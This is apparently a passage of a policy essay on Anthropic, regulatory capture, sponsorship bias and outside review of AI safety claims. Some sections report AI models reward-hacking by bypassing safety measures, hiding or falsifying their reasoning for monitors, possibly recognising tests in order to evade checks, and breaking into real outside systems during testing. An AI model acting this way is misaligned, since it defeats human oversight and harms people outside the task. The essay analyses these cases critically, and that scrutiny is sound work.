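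Most of the experts feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to seek that kind of protection, which is less convincing now. The other said that barriers to entry didn't matter when a training run cost a billion dollars. That still makes sense, because $20 million would add only 2% to the cost. But a former congressional staff member said something close to the popular charge, that a large company may ask for a law requiring what it already does so that only its competitors have to spend more.

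These opinions come from a small group, and the interviewer showed them a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. Most of the group did not think industry had captured American AI policy yet.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 cases in 100 news articles of companies or governments using tactics that can lead to capture. They sorted the tactics into 27 patterns, including lobbying, ignoring existing laws and hiring former officials. The two most common justifications in the articles were arguments for less regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

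The total of 249 is a rough count. Researchers had picked out 25 of the articles because they concerned capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters. Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the tactics changed any law. The study may also be poor at detecting companies that ask for a strict law in order to burden rivals, because this tactic has no pattern of its own and would be counted as lobbying.

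Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to oppose regulation. In 2024 Amodei responded to a proposed California safety law by saying that the science of testing AI models was too new to justify very prescriptive legislation. According to Yew and Judge, a company can develop good tests and still use them to steer regulators towards voluntary standards, which the company can later change.

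Some academics support the popular charge too. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The law professor Gregory Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) he prefers relying on old, general laws against fraud and injury to writing new ones for each technology. Both arguments are mainly about what is likely to happen, so they could be right even if the companies have mostly resisted regulation so far.

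*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material, and found little sign of it. The study examined 2,664 public comments sent to American agencies about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, civil society groups and government bodies did. But anyone can read a public comment, so a company would probably make an awkward request in a meeting instead.

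This research makes it doubtful that the popular charge of regulatory capture fits the whole industry. Anthropic could still be an exception, and David Sacks has been saying for more than a year that it is.

### Sacks against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also reported Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

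The White House and Anthropic were already fighting about state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) explains that the White House had supported a ten-year ban on them, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would cause chaos. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt". After the ban failed in Congress, the company endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures.

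Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration about so much, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

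The public text of SB 53 shows that the exemption is slightly less generous than Amodei made it sound. Smaller companies don't have to publish a detailed safety plan, which is the law's main requirement, but any that train a very large model must still publish a basic report about it and tell the state about serious incidents. Few start-ups train models that large, so Sacks's complaint is weak as applied to SB 53. Amodei's point about customers is also weak, because a company can depend on start-ups that build on its models and still want fewer start-ups that build rival ones.

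In August 2026, Sacks repeated the charge on his podcast and Amodei answered on X, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei wrote that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or amount spent on training. He also said he wanted to leave room for models with published weights while addressing their particular risks.

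Sacks then shifted his emphasis, writing that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would face long delays for approval while China had no such constraints. In his view, Amodei thinks advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, but Sacks sees centralising it as the real danger.

This argument is better than the one about start-ups, because exempting small companies doesn't answer it. An agency could exempt every start-up and still leave a few companies and the government in charge of the most powerful models. Stigler's theory also covers how officials run an agency after a law creates it, so a sensible law passed in 2027 could still produce an agency that protects the first companies it licensed throughout the 2030s.

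Kahn sided with Amodei. He noted that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family restaurants do, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He argued that the public is better off with the rules, even if they help the chains a little. This is a good reply to the claim that all regulation ends in monopoly, but it is less reassuring about AI, where the cost of chips had left only a few leading developers before there were many rules.

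### The draft that Anthropic sent to Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. If Sacks was right about the company's strategy, we would expect the bill to be strict.

Safety advocates were furious because Anthropic's draft AI safety bill was so weak. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt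 a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

The word "imminent" could have kept the government from acting on Amodei's own botnet warning until it was nearly too late. That warning, made a month earlier, was about a danger 6 to 12 months ahead. A judge could easily accept that the danger was foreseeable and still find that a risk several months away was not imminent.

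Outside evaluators would have examined each developer and its models, and would have had 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would have ruled out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wanted the same customer the next year would still have had a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

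The clause overriding state laws is harder to judge. Complying with many different state laws is a fixed cost, so in principle small companies gain most from a single federal law. But if the state laws mostly exempt small companies, as SB 53 does, most of the saving goes to large ones like Anthropic.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft read as if the company's business interests had overridden its concern for safety. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He also worried that passing a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act. Amodei had given some support to that worry in June, when he compared political institutions in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking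 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If Congress is that slow, its first AI safety law may have to last a long time.

Anthropic was soon on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put proposals from the summer into legal language because policymakers had asked to see them that way. He said that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include.

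Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people in Washington take a draft bill to be what its sponsor is asking for, and that Anthropic had therefore told Congress it would be content with very little.

A kinder explanation is that Anthropic thought only a weak law could pass, because Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed regulation. A company that expected a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a weak law to none. This explanation is less convincing because the draft also restricted the government's power to stop a model and overrode state laws already in force.

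The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its public statements, because the company did not write the draft for the public. Wei and colleagues noted that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The draft fits that pattern and is hard to reconcile with a plan to use strict rules to crush competitors. It looks more like the capture most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared.

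### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more in an essay of 30 November. He proposed a law based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

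Axios reported in December that Sacks had again called the plan regulatory capture. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most from the rules. Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that few people outside Anthropic had warmed to the plan.

The Patriot Post's question is fair, and the answer varies across parts of the plan. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already voluntarily taken first steps towards the principles, including working with embedded evaluators. A law requiring evaluators everywhere would therefore cost Anthropic less than a competitor starting from nothing. The former congressional staff member described this tactic to Wei and colleagues. But a company that adopted a practice because it was good, and then wanted everyone else to adopt it, would act the same way, so the pattern isn't evidence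 for one motive over the other.

The waiting period would affect domestic and foreign competitors differently. Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful model 120 days before its nearest rival, and each must wait 90 days before using its model to build the next one. Anthropic starts building on day 90 and the rival starts on day 210, so Anthropic is still 120 days ahead. But if the rival is a Chinese company that doesn't have to wait, it starts on day 120, and Anthropic's lead shrinks to 30 days.

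The rule would therefore preserve any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI but put any lead over a Chinese developer at risk. Sacks's warning about China is strongest here, but it counts against his claim that the plan is designed to enrich Anthropic. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls and seek a safety agreement with China. Either could reduce the risk, though the export controls would also hinder some of Anthropic's competitors.

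The speed limits might hurt Anthropic more than other companies. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that having AI build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and a company rarely asks the government to slow down work it has just told investors it depends on. It might do so if it expected a stricter limit anyway. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders wanted a bill.

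Amodei may have asked for more in November because the models had become more frightening, the leak had embarrassed him, or the election had changed what could pass. The next draft that Anthropic's lobbyists hand out should help to settle this. Including the speed limits would suggest that the essay described what the company wants, while a draft like October's would suggest that the essay was mostly for the public.

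### A lawsuit over slowing down

Companies could agree to slow down together without waiting for a law, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay on pacing, paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers regard the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors.

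In the 1950s, a group of eastern railways ran a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that antitrust law did not forbid this, even if the railways' only aim was to destroy the competition, because people have a right to ask the government for laws. By that reasoning, AI companies can ask Congress for a slowdown without violating antitrust law, however much they would profit from it.

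The second case is less favourable to the AI companies. A society of American engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors could not justify an agreement to restrict competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The AI companies' leaders have been making very nearly the same argument. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a sincere fear of catastrophe might not protect them.

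The subscribers would still have to show an agreement. Public support for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence of one, particularly when each could keep going while the others stopped. Amodei seems to have seen the difficulty, since he had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

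Antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors because customers can't easily tell a safety agreement from a cartel. In both, the companies do less and worry less about being overtaken. An antitrust waiver that let officials listen to the talks would make the two easier to tell apart.

### What the benefit proves

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, came out in favour of international limits on them after resisting regulation for years. It was in a good position to sell the substitutes. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer whether or not DuPont stood to profit from the limits, and the treaty that followed in 1987 has been one of the most successful environmental agreements.

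The scrubber rule also addressed a real danger and made money for some of its supporters, but it was a wasteful way to clean the air. Someone who knew only that both policies had industrial backers who stood to gain could not tell which policy was the good one, and certainly could not conclude that sulphur and CFCs were harmless. Likewise, a safety rule that would make Anthropic richer could be excellent or terrible.

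The benefit is still a good reason to read the rule closely, because a company that helps write a law knows which small changes in wording would be worth a lot of money to it. In the leaked draft, the word "imminent" and the clause about state laws needed this close reading. Amodei's November plan is still only an outline, and whom it favours will depend on details Congress would have to settle, such as which companies have to wait and who decides that a new model is strong enough to trigger the wait.

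## When profit favours understating the danger

Frontier AI developers almost certainly have a financial incentive to understate the danger when they reassure the public. How much this distorts their claims is less clear, because nobody has measured the effect for AI companies. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring it for drug companies, and their results are the best guide to how large the distortion can be and how it comes about.

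### What sponsorship does to medical studies

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers comparing drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding, and combined the results where the data allowed.

| Feature of the study | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
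|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable result on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio here is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

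The row on harms is the closest parallel to an AI company's reassurances about safety, and it has the weakest evidence. Only four papers had usable figures, and the interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so sponsored studies might be far more likely than others to report that a drug is safe, or somewhat less likely. The Cochrane review establishes that companies overstate benefits, but not that they understate danger, although people often cite it as proof that they do.

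Lundh and colleagues also checked the quality of the studies' methods. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So a reader who ignored the sponsor and examined only the method would often have found nothing wrong. She might have noticed a conclusion more favourable than the results, which was more common in sponsored studies.

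In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90% of the trials that a drug company had sponsored, the summary favoured the sponsor's drug. Depending on which company paid, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine. Even if companies tend to sponsor drugs that already look promising, that can't explain these contradictory results.

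### Bias without fraud

Companies could get those results without fabricating data. A company can choose a question that favours its drug, such as whether patients improve over eight weeks rather than two years. It can also choose a weak comparison. Sponsors of newer antipsychotics often tested them against high doses of haloperidol, an older drug, which made the new drugs' side effects look mild. A company can also choose which outcome to measure. A diabetes drug can lower blood sugar without preventing heart attacks, so a company that measures only blood sugar can truthfully report a success.

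A company can also decline to publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured how this had affected the published evidence on antidepressants. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, so Turner's team could compare the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were reported as not positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, whereas the FDA had counted 38 in 74, or 51%.

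Each of these choices has a counterpart in testing an AI model. Staff decide which kinds of misbehaviour to look for and how hard to try to provoke them. They can compare how often a new model deceives users with the previous model's rate, which may have been unacceptable. They can count every time a model did something forbidden, or only the times when doing so caused damage.

Tobacco companies went much further. In January 1954 they advertised in hundreds of American newspapers, promising to support research on smoking and health, then spent decades disputing evidence that their own scientists had largely accepted. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that they had deliberately deceived the public. They also paid for genuine research on other causes of lung cancer, such as asbestos. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial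 distraction".

Nothing comparable to the tobacco documents has come to light about AI developers and catastrophic risk. The nearest case that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe concerns virtual reality. Four staff members at Meta, which also trains AI models, alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect more. They gave Congress documents to support these allegations. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy.

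### Company money in AI research

Several recent studies have counted how often AI researchers have ties to companies. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. At least one author worked for a company in 28% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. In fewer than 3% of the papers, company staff wrote without academic co-authors. Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company job as a conflict of interest, but say explicitly that a conflict is not necessarily a problem.

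Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at funding rather than jobs. They searched about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funding acknowledgements. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Other researchers cited these papers unusually often, perhaps because companies fund good laboratories. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest the fall after 2020 may reflect companies publishing more of their work through their own channels. AI companies usually publish their safety reports that way too, so conference papers are a poor sample of the documents this dispute is about.

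The third count concerns social media, where the research is older and some of the same companies are involved. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with a company that owns a social media platform. Fewer than half of those articles disclosed the tie. The definition of a tie is broad, since a scientist who had written one paper with a Google employee would count even if her next article was about Facebook.

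All three studies measured ties, but none measured whether papers with ties were more likely to reach convenient or mistaken conclusions, which Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. The social media study comes closest, because it found that ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users, but it would also appear if companies gave data to people who were already studying users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that funding caused the pattern.

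The 2025 paper that describes industrial distraction gives two examples of studies involving Meta researchers that used different thresholds for statistical significance. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. When company and academic researchers together studied the 2020 American election, they found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after they corrected for the number of things they had tested, so they reported no significant effect, although the result would have counted as significant under the threshold used in the well-being research.

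The correction was good practice, and Hoes and Gilardi made a similar one in their experiments on doom headlines. But it looks bad that the possible harm had to meet a stricter standard than the possible benefit. Still, critics picked these two examples, and two examples can't show that the habit is general.

The paper mainly argues that outsiders can't settle the matter because the companies control the data. Oil companies never controlled who could measure temperatures, but Meta decides who can study what happens on Facebook. AI companies have even more control over who can study their unreleased models. Turner could measure the distortion in antidepressant research only because the FDA held a complete list of trials. Nobody outside an AI company has a complete list of its safety tests, so even a careful researcher couldn't work out what fraction of the bad results were missing.

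Sponsorship bias in AI safety claims is therefore likely but unmeasured. The medical figures are reason to take the risk seriously, but there is no reason to expect the ratio for AI companies to be 1.27 or any other number from medicine. It could be smaller, because some AI companies publish a good deal that embarrasses them, or larger, because drug companies at least have to run their trials under rules that someone else wrote.

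### Anthropic's August risk report

Without a general measurement, the next best evidence is a reassurance that outsiders have examined closely. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of the models it had on 15 July. They included Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which staff were using heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims nobody intended, from very low to low.

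The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, most of which fall into three lines of defence. The first is that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities. The second is that they probably don't have severely dangerous aims that Anthropic has missed. The third is that if they did, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop them from doing catastrophic harm. In the worst case, where a model is misaligned in everything it does and nobody has noticed, the company says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

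Three lines of defence are reassuring if they fail independently. As an illustration, if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that could recognise when it was being tested might hide its abilities, behave well while people checked its aims and evade the monitors. One fault would then defeat all three defences, and the chance of disaster would be much closer to one in ten. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

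METR, the evaluation organisation, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

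If those methods would have missed the danger, a "low" rating was almost as likely with the danger present as without it, so the rating is very weak evidence of safety, however honest the people who gave it. The reviewers' agreement adds some evidence because they had their own reason for it. But they agreed only with the rating, and reporting this as "outside experts confirm that Anthropic's safeguards work" would nearly reverse their view.

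The difference matters because some of these reasons last longer than others. Good monitoring or good alignment training might carry over to the next model, but limited ability doesn't, since the next model is meant to be more able. The limits were hard to establish even for the models in the report. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on its abilities. Based partly on general trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

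Anthropic had let the reviewers read an internal version of the report with examples that it withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read all 186 pages of the public version would therefore have been too confident in monitoring, one of the three defences. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what the monitors miss could help someone evade them. The omission still favoured Anthropic, as the 22 missing antidepressant trials favoured the drug companies.

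The review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they took the company's account of its experiments largely as given. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after its comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such harsh remarks appear, but readers wouldn't learn of such a veto if a company had used it to block a review.

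Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger from models that automate AI research.

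In January 2026, Anthropic accidentally left an early version of Opus 4.6 connected to the internet during testing, and the model broke into a real outside system. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), nobody at the company found out until August. METR's remark about incidents was accurate, because the break-in happened before the public release, but a clean record is less reassuring when the company can take seven months to notice a break-in.

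### Doubts among the staff

METR was writing about the models of mid-July. By November, both leading companies had much stronger unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

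Her sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models partly by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. If so, the monitoring that METR criticised in October would be even weaker.

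Several employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's initial training to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that staff have these fears.

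By the reasoning about statements against interest, these employees' anonymous doubts should count for a good deal, because most of the employees presumably own shares that would fall if their company could never release its best model. But anonymity removes much of the risk of speaking. Worried employees are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources is a small number beside the thousands who work at the two companies, so "many employees" could mean half of the safety researchers or a vocal few.

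Some people have said similar things under their own names. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". An outsider can't verify the claim about senior employees. The claim about methods is easier to accept, since other developers would have strong reason to announce a reliable method if they had one.

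The staff's doubts and METR's conclusion don't contradict each other. METR thought the risk from the July models was low mainly because they weren't capable enough. If the November models are far more capable, as the sources say, the main reason for METR's conclusion is weaker, and nobody can cite the October review to show that the newer models are safe.

Some insiders would respond by keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would spare the public some dangers and cost the companies sales, but it would also make the rest of the world depend even more on the companies' word. A released model has millions of users who can find its faults, whereas almost everything outsiders know about Model 2 comes from Anthropic.

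### Depending less on the company's word

Medicine reduced its problem partly by requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome before starting. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart trials funded by the American government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when registration was required, only 2 did. Other things changed over those years, but many of the early successes probably came from choosing the outcome after the trial. The researchers who ran these trials had no drug to sell, which suggests that fixing the test in advance helps even when the motive isn't commercial.

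The AI companies' version of this is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company says it will take extra precautions. Thresholds do sometimes restrain a company. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI had decided Astra had reached that level. The company would still release it broadly, but would at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

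Even with a threshold, the company decides how to measure its model and what to do when the model crosses it. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

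"Not yet by a factor of 2" is a true description of 1.97, and so is "about 2". A reader would have drawn rather different conclusions from them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. The new one may well be better, but outsiders will find it hard to tell a correction from a convenience when the company that has to obey the threshold also writes it. (Whether companies keep such pledges once competition makes them expensive is a further problem.)

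Outside testers can catch problems that a company misses or would rather not find. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope, and those actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October, alongside a second report from the institute.

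The institute's result bears on a reassurance that Anthropic gave Congress about its own incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about the company's letter, which called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". In those cases somebody had told the models that they were in a simulation and then connected them to the internet by mistake, whereas the British testers connected Mythos 5 on purpose. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached the internet, but the British test suggests that a model can misbehave there without one. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

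Even preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. Anthropic discovered the January case only because staff assembling records to send to METR noticed a batch that the search had missed.

Access also has weaknesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw all of METR's authority. Embedded evaluators need the company's permission to stay. The supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them, don't need the bank's. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Evaluators' funding raises further questions about their independence. A partial answer is to examine several companies at once, so that no single one controls the evaluator's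 access. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Evaluators who get more access may also be able to publish less of what they learn. METR saw little beyond the internal report for the October review, and Anthropic cut nothing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

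That reason is hard to argue with, because if a faster race is dangerous, so are secrets that would help competitors. But a company that cared only about money would also want to protect them. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and to list the kinds of evidence affected, so readers can see how much of the case they have to take on METR's word. That is better than having to take the whole case on Anthropic's word.

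The last remedy is to publish unfavourable results routinely. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Publishing these figures lets outsiders see how thorough the search was and where it might have failed. Claude's review is one obvious place, because Anthropic relied on its own model to recognise misconduct by its own models.

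Companies that publish safety information give their critics most of the material for criticising them. A comparison of AI developers, reported by Axios, gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failing marks for publishing no safety framework, but each got only a single bad grade, while Anthropic's 186 pages led to months of embarrassing headlines. If readers punish disclosure more than silence, companies will disclose less. A legal duty to publish would reduce the temptation to withhold information, because it would apply to every developer.

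When publication is voluntary, readers also can't tell how many other tests were run. To show them, a developer would have to give an outsider a list of its planned safety tests before running them, and the results afterwards, as drug companies do with the FDA. Embedded evaluators could keep this list, but they would also need permission to publish how many of the tests went badly, even if the details stayed secret.

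## The argument that a careful company must succeed commercially

Publishing embarrassing test results, delaying models and monitoring agents all cost money. Anthropic's leaders say the company's profits do more than pay for this work, because a careful company has to succeed commercially to make AI safer at all. OpenAI's founders started from much the same argument, which has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whatever any one company does. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that if AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.
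2. The outcome depends on how carefully people build it. Amodei wrote in November that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".
3. This company is more careful than those that would otherwise lead. Anthropic answered Coxon's resignation by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.
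4. A company needs frontier models to have influence. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives this as the reason that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".
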